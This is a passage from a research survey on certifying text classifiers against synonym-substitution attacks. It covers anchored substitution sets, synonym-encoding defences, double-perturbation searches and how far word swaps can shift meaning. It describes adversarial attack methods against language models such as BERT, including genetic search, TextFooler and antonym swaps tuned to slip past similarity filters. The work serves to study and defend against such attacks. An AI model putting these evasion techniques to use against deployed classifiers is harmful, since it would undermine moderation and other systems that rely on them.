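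BAE, which uses BERT to propose replacements, has been implemented both ways. BAE's own code compared each new text with the text just before the change, according to an email from a BAE author quoted in the notes to TextAttack's recipe. The author also explained how to use the original text instead, and the recipe does so, which means the two implementations can permit different sentences.

A filter that compares each candidate with the original sentence can still depend on earlier changes. TextAttack's constraints compare the reference with the whole candidate text, including every change made so far. Jia and colleagues instead score each substitute with the original words around it, so TextAttack's recipe for their attack, *Faster Alzantot Genetic Algorithm*, does not search exactly the set they certify. In TextAttack, two substitutes that pass separately may fail together, and a substitute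 that fails by itself may pass after another change has made the passage more probable. If this attack flips a label, the certificate is wrong only if the altered sentence belongs to the certified set.

Yoo and colleagues define an attack's search space similarly, as the altered texts that satisfy every constraint when compared with the original. That definition is clear and does not depend on the order of the changes. But a constraint on the whole text links the word choices, so the search space is generally not a product set. One could still certify the larger product set that contains it.

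### Why a lower success rate does not measure anchoring

Morris and colleagues compare the attacks they reimplemented in TextAttack with the published results. For the genetic attack on an IMDB LSTM, the success rate fell from 97.0% in the original paper to 73.0% in the reimplementation, which follows Jia and colleagues' version, and the share of words changed fell from 14.7% to 4.0%. Morris and colleagues expected a lower success rate because the reimplementation has "more rigorous linguistic constraints". Its language model uses more context (up to five words), and it compares perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) with that of the original text instead of the previous version.

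Comparing with the original text is usually stricter than comparing with the latest version. Suppose a passage's log probability may fall at most 5 below that of the reference text. If the reference is the latest version, three changes to the same passage may lower it by 15, making the passage about 3.3 million times less probable. If the reference is the original, the total drop is at most 5. Comparing with the original is looser only when earlier changes have made the passage more probable than it was in the original.

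But the two experiments differ in several other ways:

- The original filter keeps the four best candidates, however badly they fit. The reimplementation rejects any candidate that lowers the log probability by more than a set amount.
- Morris and colleagues attacked their library's own pretrained LSTM, not the network from the 2018 paper.
- The original test used 1,000 reviews, cut to 100 words each. The new one used 100 reviews, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way.

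The ban on repeats is also new, and it is part of anchoring. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap, but we can't tell from the figures how much each of the other causes contributed.

Changing the synonym lists and similarity checks can have an even larger effect. Yoo and colleagues forbade repeats in all their tests and ran the same genetic search against BERT on Yelp reviews. The search succeeded on 37.6% of reviews with counter-fitted neighbours, 62.1% with WordNet synonyms and 89.3% with HowNet substitutes, though the similarity checks also varied somewhat between these tests. Yoo and colleagues warn that when a paper changes both the search method and the permitted texts, nobody can tell which change affected the success rate.

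Differences in constraints have already misled researchers comparing attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because TextFooler's constraints were looser, but the result suggested that its search method was better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's on 91.1%.

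Jia and colleagues' results suggest that an anchored attack can still be very effective. With fixed lists and no repeats, their attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained LSTM on IMDB to 6.9%. They ran 40 rounds instead of 20 and let the attack change any number of words, so this result is not directly comparable with the 2018 one either. Measuring the effect of anchoring would require running the same attack twice on the same network and reviews, changing only the reference text and the rule on repeats.

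## Synonym chains across the vocabulary and certificates for neighbouring sentences

When the original sentence determines the allowed substitutes, an attack can't follow a chain of synonyms away from that sentence. But the synonym lists still contain these chains, and each sentence along a chain has its own anchored set. Because these sets overlap, no useful classifier can have a certificate for all of them.

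### One class from "good" to "terrible"

The simplest defence against synonym swaps is to give synonyms the same word vector. If "film" and "movie" share a vector, replacing one with the other cannot affect the prediction. This would work for any network and any number of swaps, without interval bounds or voting. But each word must then also share a vector with its synonyms' synonyms, so the defence has to give one vector to all words linked by a chain of synonyms.

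Jia and colleagues calculated how this would affect their vocabulary of 50,000 words. A single class would contain 19,122 of them, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The 24,389 words without neighbours would each stay separate, leaving 6,489 words for all the other classes. The largest class would therefore contain about three quarters of the words that have any neighbours.

A short chain such as "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre", "poor", "terrible" would lead from praise to criticism, though no single step looks unreasonable. One doubtful pair is also enough to join two large classes, so the size of a class depends on the worst pairs in the list rather than on typical ones.

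If all the words in a class shared one vector, "a good film" and "a terrible film" would be the same input, and training could not separate them. The classifier could still use words outside the big class, but it would lose the words that matter most for sentiment. Jia and colleagues rejected the idea for this reason.

### Merging some synonyms but not all

Two defences merge words anyway and stop before the classes get that large. The first is the Synonym Encoding Method, which Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, place in front of an ordinary classifier. It replaces each word with a code word before the classifier reads the text. The program assigns the codes by going through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word that has no code yet, it does the following:

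1. Look up the word's ten nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a distance of 0.5.
2. If any of them already has a code, take the code of the closest one. Otherwise, use the word itself as a new code.
3. Give the same code to all the neighbours that still have none.

The clusters stay small because the program never merges two existing codes. In the chain above, suppose that only adjacent words are neighbours and that "good" is the most frequent word, followed by "poor". "Good" passes its code to "decent", and "poor" passes its code to "mediocre" and "terrible". "Passable" then joins whichever side is closer, so praise and criticism have different codes. If "passable" were the second most frequent word instead, it would take the code of "good" from "decent" and pass it to "mediocre". "Poor" would then take that code from "mediocre" and pass it to "terrible", so all six words would have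 the same code.

Processing frequent words first makes common words more likely to start their own clusters, but doesn't guarantee it. In the experiments, a random order hardly changed accuracy on unaltered texts but made the defence much weaker under attack.

The method costs little accuracy. Over four network types and three datasets, the loss on unaltered texts was between 0.5 and 2.8 points. The IMDB results below include the worst result under any of three search attacks, which Wang and colleagues ran on samples of 200 texts:

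| Network (IMDB) | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, encoded | Worst attack, ordinary | Worst attack, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.7% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 66.4% |
| LSTM | 87.3% | 86.8% | 2.2% | 72.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 88.2% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 71.6% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 89.5% | 24.5% | 89.3% |

The attacks still succeed fairly often on the first three networks because some synonyms have different codes. If "passable" has the code "good" and "mediocre" has the code "poor", swapping one for the other changes the classifier's input. The encoder therefore gives no guarantee for the full synonym lists, and these figures are accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. Raising the distance limit above 0.5 gives more synonyms the same code, but it weakened the defence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to "semantic drifts".

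Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that the encoder limits what the network can express. Wang and colleagues tried to address this kind of concern by replacing 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary words, which lowered accuracy by only 2.4%. That isn't very reassuring for sentiment classification, because a news item usually has several words that reveal its topic, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective. The small losses in the table are better evidence against the objection.

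The second defence, *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020), deals with typos and lets an attacker make one small spelling change inside every word. Two vocabulary words are linked if they share a possible typo. For instance, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" also shares a typo with "about". Full chaining puts "at" and "about" in one cluster even though they have no typo in common.

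Their alternative starts with every word in its own cluster and keeps making the merger that most improves a combined score, until no merger helps. One part of the score, stability, falls with the number of different codes that a word's typos can lead to. The other, fidelity, falls when a cluster mixes words that the classifier needs to tell apart. For two single words with frequencies ρ₁ and ρ₂, their formula for the fidelity lost by merging works out as

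2ρ₁ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂).

Merging two words that each make up 1% of the text adds a penalty of 0.01, while merging one of them with a word a hundred times rarer adds about 0.0002. The procedure therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones and keep common words separate. "At" and "about" can have different codes, though this leaves some instability for "abet".

Most sentences have only a few possible encodings, so Jones and colleagues could run BERT on all of them and measure true robust accuracy. The averages over six language tasks were:

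| Encoding in front of BERT | Unaltered texts | Correct on every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | At most 6.6% |
| Full chaining | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Limited merging | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Limited merging does better on both measures. It still loses ten points on unaltered texts, far more than the synonym encoder does, but it comes with a guarantee.

Full chaining does much better when further substitutions add no new words. Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who may rearrange a word's inner letters in any way. Rearranging them twice gives nothing that a single rearrangement couldn't, so each cluster contains only words with the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. Accuracy was then 81.4% both on unaltered texts and on every rearrangement, just 4.8 points below ordinary BERT. With synonyms, by contrast, a second step often leads to a word that nobody would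 put on the original word's list. Jones and colleagues write that their framework extends easily to synonyms, which may be true if merging is limited, but full chaining would recreate the class of 19,122 words.

### Why some sentences cannot have a certificate

Anchored certificates avoid this problem for one sentence at a time, because they allow "good" to match "decent" without forcing it to match "terrible". The problem returns if every sentence is supposed to have a certificate.

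Two texts are neighbours if a single listed swap turns one into the other, and a family is all the texts connected by chains of neighbours. If every text in a family has a certificate for its anchored set with R = 1, the classifier must give the whole family one label. For any two neighbours, the anchored set of at least one contains the other, and the certificate for that set proves that they have the same label. All the texts in a chain of neighbours therefore have the same label, and such a chain connects any two texts in the family.

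A larger budget doesn't help, because its sets contain the sets for R = 1. The method used to prove the certificates doesn't matter either, since the argument uses only what they guarantee. Filtering the lists by context may remove some links and break up a family, but the argument still applies to the remaining links.

One-word reviews show where the certificates fail. Suppose each word in the earlier chain has only the adjacent words on its list, and the classifier puts the boundary between "passable" and "mediocre":

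| Review | Label | Anchored set | Certificate possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | good, decent | Yes |
| decent | positive | good, decent, passable | Yes |
| passable | positive | decent, passable, mediocre | No |
| mediocre | negative | passable, mediocre, poor | No |
| poor | negative | mediocre, poor, terrible | Yes |
| terrible | negative | poor, terrible | Yes |

Moving the boundary only changes which two reviews have no certificate. Any classifier that tells "good" from "terrible" must change its label somewhere along the chain, and the reviews on either side of that change cannot both have certificates. If the lists are symmetric, neither can have one. All six reviews can have certificates only if the classifier gives them the same label, as it would if the class were merged.

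The same point is familiar from work on images and other numerical data. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, note that robustness cannot hold at every point unless the classifier is degenerate. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for every classifier that uses more than one label and extend it to discrete inputs, provided at least one input feature may change. In their setting a feature can take any value. For text, this would mean that any word may replace any other, as in the sets that *CluCERT* and RanMASK certify, so all texts of the same length would form one family. Synonym lists restrict the classifier less because it can still give different labels to different families.

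A certificate for one review is valid for that review's substitution set, whether or not other reviews have certificates. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". Their argument applies to a definition that requires a guarantee around every input, which no useful classifier can satisfy.

### Why certified accuracy on test reviews can still be high

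Certified accuracy is measured only on test texts, and few of them may lie near the boundary. The limit hardly matters for long reviews, because two product sets share a sentence only if the original texts have the same length and their substitution sets share a word at every position. Two separately written 200-word IMDB reviews will almost never meet that condition.

If no positive review's set overlaps with a negative review's set, a classifier can label every sentence in these sets correctly by giving it the label of the review its set came from. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves more generally that, for inputs with a measure of distance, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust on the given examples if those with different labels are far enough apart. Finding such a classifier by training and getting it to work on new reviews are separate problems.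 The constancy argument does not explain why Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of their IMDB reviews instead of nearly all of them.

Izza and Marques-Silva also object that testing robustness on sampled points can miss the points where it fails. This is true, and it limits what we can conclude from the 74.2%. Since the 1,000 test reviews were a random sample, we can expect a similar share of other unaltered IMDB reviews to have certificates, within about three points. We can't infer from this figure how many reviews would have certificates after someone edited them.

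### Certifying a text that someone may already have edited

In experiments, researchers build each set around a test review that they know is unaltered. A deployed classifier has only the text it receives, so the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues, for instance, rewords that text. If an attacker has already changed x into y, the certificate covers the set around y.

This still works if the synonym lists are symmetric and do not depend on context, because x is then in the set around y whenever y is in the set around x. A certificate for y therefore proves that y and the unknown original have the same label, so the edit has not changed the prediction. Ye and colleagues assume symmetry, and their similarity threshold ensures it.

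Lists of the eight nearest words need not be symmetric, so the set around the edited text may leave out the original. A certificate for the edited text then gives no guarantee about the original's label. Adding word B to word A's list whenever A is on B's list would repair the guarantee, but some lists would grow beyond eight words and certificates would become harder to get.

The language-model filter of Jia and colleagues causes the same problem. Suppose an edit raises a passage's log probability from −60 to −50. The filter allows this because it rejects only drops of more than 5. Starting from the edited passage, restoring the original word would lower the log probability by 10, so the filter excludes that word.

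Certificates for the original texts are still valid. If x has one, every permitted edit of x keeps x's label, even if the edited text has no certificate of its own. But the operator doesn't have x. In the one-word example, "decent" has a certificate, so an attacker who changes it to "passable" does not change the label. The operator sees only "passable", which has no certificate, and cannot tell whether the original was "decent" or "mediocre".

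Leino and colleagues let the classifier decline to answer when it has no certificate. In the example, it would label four of the reviews and decline "passable" and "mediocre". Any two reviews that get different labels are then at least three swaps apart. For numerical inputs, Leino and colleagues prove the equivalent result that certified points with different labels are more than two radii apart. Declining those two reviews seems reasonable, but it lets an attacker prevent the classifier from giving any label by changing "decent" to "passable", even though that change can't produce a wrong label.

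To rule that out, the neighbours of a text need certificates too. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) defines a stricter property of this kind, called resilience. A classifier is resilient on an input if it labels the input correctly and is robust on it and on all nearby inputs that the test set might have contained instead. The paper illustrates the difference with a decision tree that is robust on 70% of one small test set but only 40% of another with slightly different points. In the one-word example, four of the six reviews have certificates, but only two of those, "good" and "terrible", have neighbours that are all certified.

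### Testing synonym swaps on nearby sentences

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, looked for failures of this sort near real test sentences. They first change a few words of a sentence from SST-2 to get another natural sentence, which need not mean the same thing. Then they test whether a single synonym swap in the new sentence changes the prediction. The procedure has three steps:

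1. Pick a listed synonym pair that applies to the sentence, choosing the pair whose two words get the most different scores when the classifier sees each word alone.
2. Change other words with a language model that fills in blanks, keeping at most its 20 best suggestions for each position.
3. Look for a new sentence on which swapping the chosen pair flips the label.

One version tries every sentence that can be made by changing at most two words. Another allows up to six changes and keeps the 20 most promising sentences after each round. Both were run on four types of network with certified training. Three were trained with the IBP method of Jia and colleagues, and the fourth was a three-layer transformer trained for up to six swaps with the software from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The final swap always came from the synonym list used in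 the certified training.

The table gives the share of sentences for which each search succeeded. The first column is for an ordinary genetic attack on the test sentence itself:

| Network with certified training | Genetic attack | Search within 2 words | Search within 6 words | Random changes, up to 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.4% | 18.8% |
| Convolutional | 23.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 22.3% |
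| LSTM | 24.0% | 62.9% | 77.5% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 56.0% | 91.2% | 96.2% | 25.1% |

Most test sentences are within one or two word changes of a sentence on which a listed synonym swap changes the model's prediction. When the search was allowed to change up to six words, successful searches changed only 1.3 to 1.8 on average. Certified training made little difference to the two-word search, which succeeded on 95.3% of sentences for an ordinary convolutional network and 91.0% for the certified one.

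The genetic attack's 56% on the transformer is harder to explain. Earlier tests of that training method certified about 77% of SST-2 sentences for six swaps, nearly all the sentences the network got right. The attack probably used some substitutes outside the certified lists.

The searches don't break any certificate. A certificate covers only the test sentence's own synonym variants, and the nearby sentence is usually not one of them. Zhang and colleagues write that the certified networks are robust on the test sentences but lack this stronger, "second-order" robustness.

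How worrying this is depends on what one expects from a classifier. By the constancy argument, certificates must fail somewhere between praise and criticism, and in a short sentence changing one word can be enough to reach that point. In one example with an ordinarily trained network, the search turned "a charming and sometimes affecting journey" into "a charming and sometimes painful journey". Replacing "sometimes" with "often" then changed the prediction from negative to positive. The sentence with "painful" is ambiguous, and the network's confidence in its negative prediction was only 59% before the swap.

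Other cases look more like errors. One example starts from a sentence describing a film that "resembles a bad high school production of grease". After the search had changed "grease" to "musicals", replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" changed a certified network's prediction from negative to positive. "Unhealthy" matches the wrong sense of "bad" here, but it is still negative. Human annotators judged that most of the final swaps left the sentiment unchanged, so many of the flips are probably mistakes by the classifier.

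The success rates also count a sentence as a failure if the search finds even one bad neighbour. With 20 suggestions per position, a 20-word sentence has up to 400 neighbours at one changed word and tens of thousands at two. When Zhang and colleagues changed up to six words at random instead of searching, they found a label-flipping swap for only 15% to 25% of the sentences. A few innocent edits are therefore unlikely to flip the label, but an attacker who can query the classifier will usually find edits that do.

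## Does fixing substitutes by the original sentence keep its meaning fixed?

A certificate for one review's anchored set is valid even if neighbouring reviews have none, but its value depends on which sentences the set contains. Ye and colleagues expect every sentence in the set to mean the same to human readers as the original. Huang and colleagues describe the changes they certify against as "semantically invariant". Both papers treat this as a starting assumption. The way they build their sets suggests an argument with three premises:

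1. Each allowed swap, made by itself in the original sentence, preserves the sentence's meaning.
2. Swaps at different positions do not interact, so a swap that is harmless in the original sentence stays harmless after other words have changed.
3. Many small changes in meaning add up to at most a small change.

If all three premises hold, every sentence in the anchored set means the same as the original. Anchoring helps with only the first premise, by requiring each new word to come from the original word's list rather than the list of a later replacement.

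### Exact and inexact synonyms

The argument works for exact synonyms because it follows from the principle of compositionality, under which the structure of an expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) presents this principle as a basic assumption of most work on meaning. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" changes neither the structure nor the meaning of any part, so the sentence keeps its meaning however many such replacements someone makes.

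But if synonyms were exact, anchoring would be unnecessary, because replacing "good" with words that mean exactly the same thing could never lead to "terrible". Anchoring is useful only because listed synonyms differ slightly in meaning, and compositionality doesn't guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning when a word is replaced by a slightly different one. The meanings of the words still help determine the meaning of the sentence, but a small change in one word's meaning may cause a large change in the sentence's meaning.

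MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, work out what we can still know about how a sentence's meaning relates to the original after several inexact edits. They assign each edit one of seven relations, then join these relations in sequence. The relations include equivalence ("couch" and "sofa"), forward entailment (every crow is a bird), reverse entailment, and alternation (nothing is both a cat and a dog). Joining equivalence to any relation leaves that relation unchanged, so exact synonyms lose no information about how the two texts relate. Moving to a more general word and then to a more specific one loses much of it, because five of the seven relations are then possible between the first text and the last.

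Meaning can drift at a single word, as when "crow" becomes "bird" and then "sparrow". Anchoring blocks that chain unless "sparrow" is already on the list for "crow". But meaning can also drift across two words, as when "a crow sang" becomes "a bird sang" and then "a bird crooned". No word has changed more than once, yet neither the first sentence nor the last implies the other.

When MacCartney and Manning joined relations drawn at random, it took only five joins on average to lose all certainty about how the two ends were related. Synonym lists are much better than random, so we can't infer from this how many swaps a review can tolerate. But in their model, certainty is lost as inexact edits accumulate, even if each edit changes a different word.

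### How far the meaning can move in the best case

Suppose we could measure the distance D between the meanings of two sentences, and that going through a third sentence never makes the distance shorter. Suppose also that every allowed swap moves the meaning by at most e, whatever the other words are at that point. If an anchored sentence x′ differs from x at k positions, with k ≤ R, we can make the changes one at a time and call the successive texts x₀ = x, x₁, …, x_k = x′. Then

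D(x, x′) ≤ D(x₀, x₁) + D(x₁, x₂) + … + D(x_{k−1}, x_k) ≤ R × e.

The same reasoning limits a chain of T steps to T × e. The two limits are equal for the same number of steps, but a chain can apply all its steps to one word, moving it as far as T × e from where it started, while each word in an anchored set contributes at most e.

The difference is larger if the budget counts changed words rather than steps. With R = 3, a chain could replace each of three words four times, giving a limit of 12e, compared with 3e for the anchored set.

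Anchoring therefore caps the drift at each word, but the total still grows with the number of words changed. The third premise is plausible if R is 3 and e is small. It is much less plausible without a budget, as in the experiments by Ye et al. and Jia et al. If 100 words of a review have substitutes, the limit on total drift is 100e, so e would have to be tiny for the limit to guarantee much.

The limit has to allow for shifts in meaning that all point the same way, because a certificate covers every sentence in the set. This can easily happen in a film review, where every swap can make the praise a little weaker. In other sentences, the shifts may partly cancel. If they all pointed in unrelated directions, like lines at right angles, 100 swaps would move the meaning by about √100 × e, or 10e. Random rewording may behave a bit like this.

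### From a rave to polite approval in five swaps

Suppose a review calls a film "excellent, gripping and often very funny", and the lists allow one milder substitute for each of the five words that carry the praise:

| Step | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | excellent, gripping and often very funny |
| 1 | excellent → good | good, gripping and often very funny |
| 2 | gripping → engaging | good, engaging and often very funny |
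| 3 | often → sometimes | good, engaging and sometimes very funny |
| 4 | very → quite | good, engaging and sometimes quite funny |
| 5 | funny → amusing | good, engaging and sometimes quite amusing |

Few readers would see much difference between one row and the next, but the first is an enthusiastic recommendation and the last is polite approval. No position changes twice, and every new word comes from the original word's list, so the last phrase belongs to the anchored set for R = 5. Every sentence in an anchored set can be reached by a chain of substitutions like this one.

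Anchoring does stop the praise from weakening further. A chain of substitutions could go on to change "good" to "decent" and then to "passable", but the anchored set allows only words on the list for "excellent", so it stops at "good" unless that list contains weaker words.

The least convincing swap is "often" to "sometimes", but even without it the result is "good, engaging and often quite amusing", which is still a long way from the original. "Quite" usually weakens an adjective in British English but often strengthens it in American English, so even a single pair of words may have no value of e that suits all readers.

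### Swaps that go wrong at the first step

The first premise fails too. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues print altered reviews that three of their networks misclassified, chosen at random from the successes of their genetic attack. The attack followed the anchored rules, including the language-model filter, but some of the changes are still absurd:

| Original | Altered | Problem |
|---|---|---|
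| shot on a small budget | murdered on a tiny budget | "Shot" means filmed here |
| ca n't wait till this comes out | could n't wait unless this comes out | "Unless" is not a synonym of "till" in any sense |
| some deleted scenes as well | some deleted scenes as good | "As well" is a fixed phrase |
| recommend a film […] over this one | recommend a film […] finished this one | "Over" does not mean ended here |
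| The acting brought to life | The behaving brought to life | "Acting" means performing here |
| When a stiff turns up | When a rigid turns up | "Stiff" is slang for a corpse here |

None of these errors depends on accumulated changes. "Murdered" replaced "shot" directly, and the sentence would be just as wrong if nothing else had changed. These examples come from successful attacks, so they show that the sets contain such sentences but not how common they are.

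Four of the six are wrong-sense substitutions, which happen because a synonym list usually pools all the senses of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, "recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, with "commend" as a synonym, or to push for something, with "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms. A program that pools the two lists can produce "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee found that such swaps are common in published attacks.

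This failure is the easiest to fix inside an anchored set. They advise working out which sense the word has in the sentence and using only the synonyms of that sense. The list at position i may depend on the original sentence in any way, as long as it doesn't depend on the other swaps, so the set would still be a product and the proof methods would work as before. How well this works in practice depends on how reliably a program can identify the sense, and it wouldn't help with "unless", which is just a bad entry.

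The effects of substitutes with the wrong sense can also add up. In one of the printed reviews, which praises a horror film, the attack changed 18 words. A "genuinely frightening portrayal" became an "honestly terrible description", a "truly creepy" actor became "truly horrible", a "moody, spooky score" became a "lunatic, terrible score", and the downbeat ending became "dismal". "Terrible" and "horrible" can mean frightening, which is praise for a horror film, but most readers will take them to mean bad. One such phrase might pass as a slip, but with four the reviewer seems to dislike half the film, although the review still praises the script and most of the acting.

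### Swaps that depend on each other

The same swap can have opposite effects in different sentences. Changing "best" to "better" in "the best films ever made" weakens the praise. The attack made the same swap in another of the printed reviews, which says that a film is "not director Elia Kazan's best work". There it made the criticism harsher, because a film that isn't Kazan's best work could be his second best, but one that isn't among his better work is one of his weaker films.

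MacCartney and Manning explain reversals like this by the effect of "not" on entailment. The best film is always among the better ones, so if a film is not among the better ones, it is not the best. Words such as "no" and "without" also reverse entailment. Exact synonyms remain equivalent under negation. But a synonym list uses the same distance between "best" and "better" whether or not "not" comes before them.

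In principle, a test of each swap in the original sentence could take "not" into account, because the word is there. What it can't take into account is a context that another swap will change later. In one of the printed reviews, a television show that was "rarely funny" became "rarely hilarious". Suppose the list for "rarely" also allowed "occasionally", which describes much the same frequency. The table shows the four possible phrases, with invented scores for how favourable a reader might find them:

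| | funny | hilarious |
|---|---|---|
| rarely | −2 (a clear complaint) | −1 (a milder complaint) |
| occasionally | 0 (neutral) | +2 (praise) |

Changing only "funny" raises the score by 1, and changing only "rarely" raises it by 2. Making both changes raises it by 4, more than the sum. The stronger adjective only softens a complaint after "rarely", but it adds to the praise after "occasionally". MacCartney and Manning note that the order of edits can matter when one edit changes the context's effect on another.

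A similar problem occurs with set constructions. One reviewer called a film "the single most horrible movie i have ever seen", and the attack changed this to "the single greatest horrifying movie". Changing only "horrible" to "horrifying" would have given a reasonable paraphrase, and changing only "most" to "greatest" would have been clumsy. With both changes, the phrase sounds like praise for a horror film.

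Repeated words cause a different problem, because the product set lets each occurrence change separately. The review of the television show distinguishes "good cliched writing" from "bad cliched writing" and says the show had the bad kind. The altered version distinguishes "good corny writing" from "wicked corny writing", but then says the show has "wicked cliched writing". Changing "cliched" to "corny" all three times would have kept the connection between the distinction and the criticism of the show. The product set contains that consistent version as well as many inconsistent ones. "Wicked" is also a poor choice, because before "corny" it can mean "very".

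The limit of R × e assumes that a swap moves the meaning by at most e, whatever the other words are. The one-at-a-time filter of Jia and colleagues doesn't test this assumption. Defining e as the largest effect a swap has in any context would make the limit hold automatically, but e might then be too large to be useful. Even replacing "film" with "movie" can make a true sentence false, as in "The word 'film' has four letters."

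*A reconception of meaning* discusses a related proposal by the philosopher Nelson Goodman that two expressions are synonymous to the extent that they can replace each other in the contexts that matter. The paper argues that these contexts should include quotations, as in "the word 'film'", which would make only identical expressions perfectly interchangeable. A synonym list can ignore quotations, but negation and comparison are too common in reviews to ignore. Adding up fixed distances between words therefore doesn't limit how much the meaning of the sentence can change.

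### Is it enough for the label to survive?

A certificate is about labels, so perhaps the meaning can change as long as the correct label stays the same, which is all that Jia and colleagues require. This argument is strong for two-label sentiment. A film "murdered on a tiny budget" makes no sense, but any reader would still call the review positive because it also says that the film looks fabulous and has good performances. "Good, engaging and sometimes quite amusing" is positive too.

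The reply is weaker when the labels are finer. On the five-star versions of Yelp and Amazon, changing "excellent" to "good" and "often" to "sometimes" could well lower the label by a star. SNLI labels are also more sensitive to changes in meaning, as noted earlier.

Nor does the argument work automatically once "label" replaces "meaning". Each swap may preserve the label by itself while several together do not. Let m be the distance between a review's verdict and the point at which a human reader would change the label. If each swap moves the verdict by at most e, the label is safe as long as

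R × e < m.

With m = 1 and e = 0.3, three swaps are safe and a fourth might not be. A rave review has a larger m than a mixed one, so a number of swaps that is safe for the rave can be too many for the mixed review. The formula also assumes that swaps don't interact.

Long reviews are partly protected from meaning drift because they repeat themselves. A reviewer who likes a film usually praises several things about it, and a few bad swaps won't hide that. But without a limit on the number of swaps, every word that has substitutes can change, and all the praise can fade at once. The printed reviews may show less drift than the certified set allows, because a genetic attack normally stops once it has flipped the label, while the set also contains sentences with many more changes. The single sentences in SST have little repetition to protect them.

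A small budget limits accumulated drift more directly. With R = 3, which Huang and colleagues used in training, the rave in the earlier example can weaken only to something like "good, engaging and sometimes very funny". But a single bad swap can still change the meaning. The attack on the horror review replaced "creepy" with "horrible". In a one-line review of a horror film, that swap would turn "a truly creepy film" into "a truly horrible film", which reverses the verdict at R = 1. Swaps can also interact once the budget allows two of them.

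### Limiting the change to the whole sentence

Another option is to compare each complete altered sentence with the original and exclude it if the similarity is below a threshold. This could address both accumulation and interaction, because the comparison covers the whole sentence. It would cap the total drift at any R, provided the similarity measure is accurate.

The usual similarity measures aren't very good at detecting changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder on AG News texts by replacing one to ten words with a single kind of substitute, such as synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in the wrong sense, or antonyms. Similarity fell as more words changed, so a threshold would somewhat limit the accumulation of changes. But it fell about as fast for synonyms as for antonyms. Even with random common words, average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, and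 attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. Such a limit depends more on how many words have changed than on what the changes mean.

A deliberate search can find substitutions that change the meaning more than these averages suggest. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a search that replaces at least a minimum number of words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. A set defined by that score would include any sentence the search finds, and a certificate would have to cover it.

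In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) certify regions in a space where each point represents a whole sentence. One of their tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model rephrased one such question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about whether the chatbot is human. If the point for the rephrased question lies in the certified region, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer for it.

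Such errors are hard to find by inspecting the region, because there is no general way to turn a point back into a sentence. Smaller regions are easier to certify, but Casadio and colleagues found that small regions around single sentences contain few or no other sentences. They got better results with regions built around several rewordings of a sentence, and they propose measuring how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside a region.

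A similarity limit on the whole text links the word choices, so the set is no longer a product, however good the similarity measure is. Certifying the larger product set instead would be sound, but then the limit would not make a certificate any easier to get. A limit on the sum of fixed per-word penalties would be easier to handle. The word-by-word recursion for the count budget could track the total so far, and *Text-CRS* already certifies a limit on the sum of synonym ranks. But such a sum misses interactions between words, which are a large part of the reason for looking at the whole sentence.

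## What human judges and dictionary checks show

Jia and colleagues based their certified sets on the synonym lists of the genetic attack and cited a human study in support. In that study, Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered IMDB reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, barely on the similar side of the 2.5 midpoint, although most of the words had stayed the same. Alzantot and colleagues nevertheless call this a small difference.

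### Labels survive better than meaning

Asking people how similar two texts are may overstate how well attacks preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that people tend to call two texts similar when most of the words match, even if the other words change the meaning, so they asked about meaning instead. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and collected ten ratings of each on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the claim that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

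Morris and colleagues required an average rating of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. The workers often disagreed, and on a typical text only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

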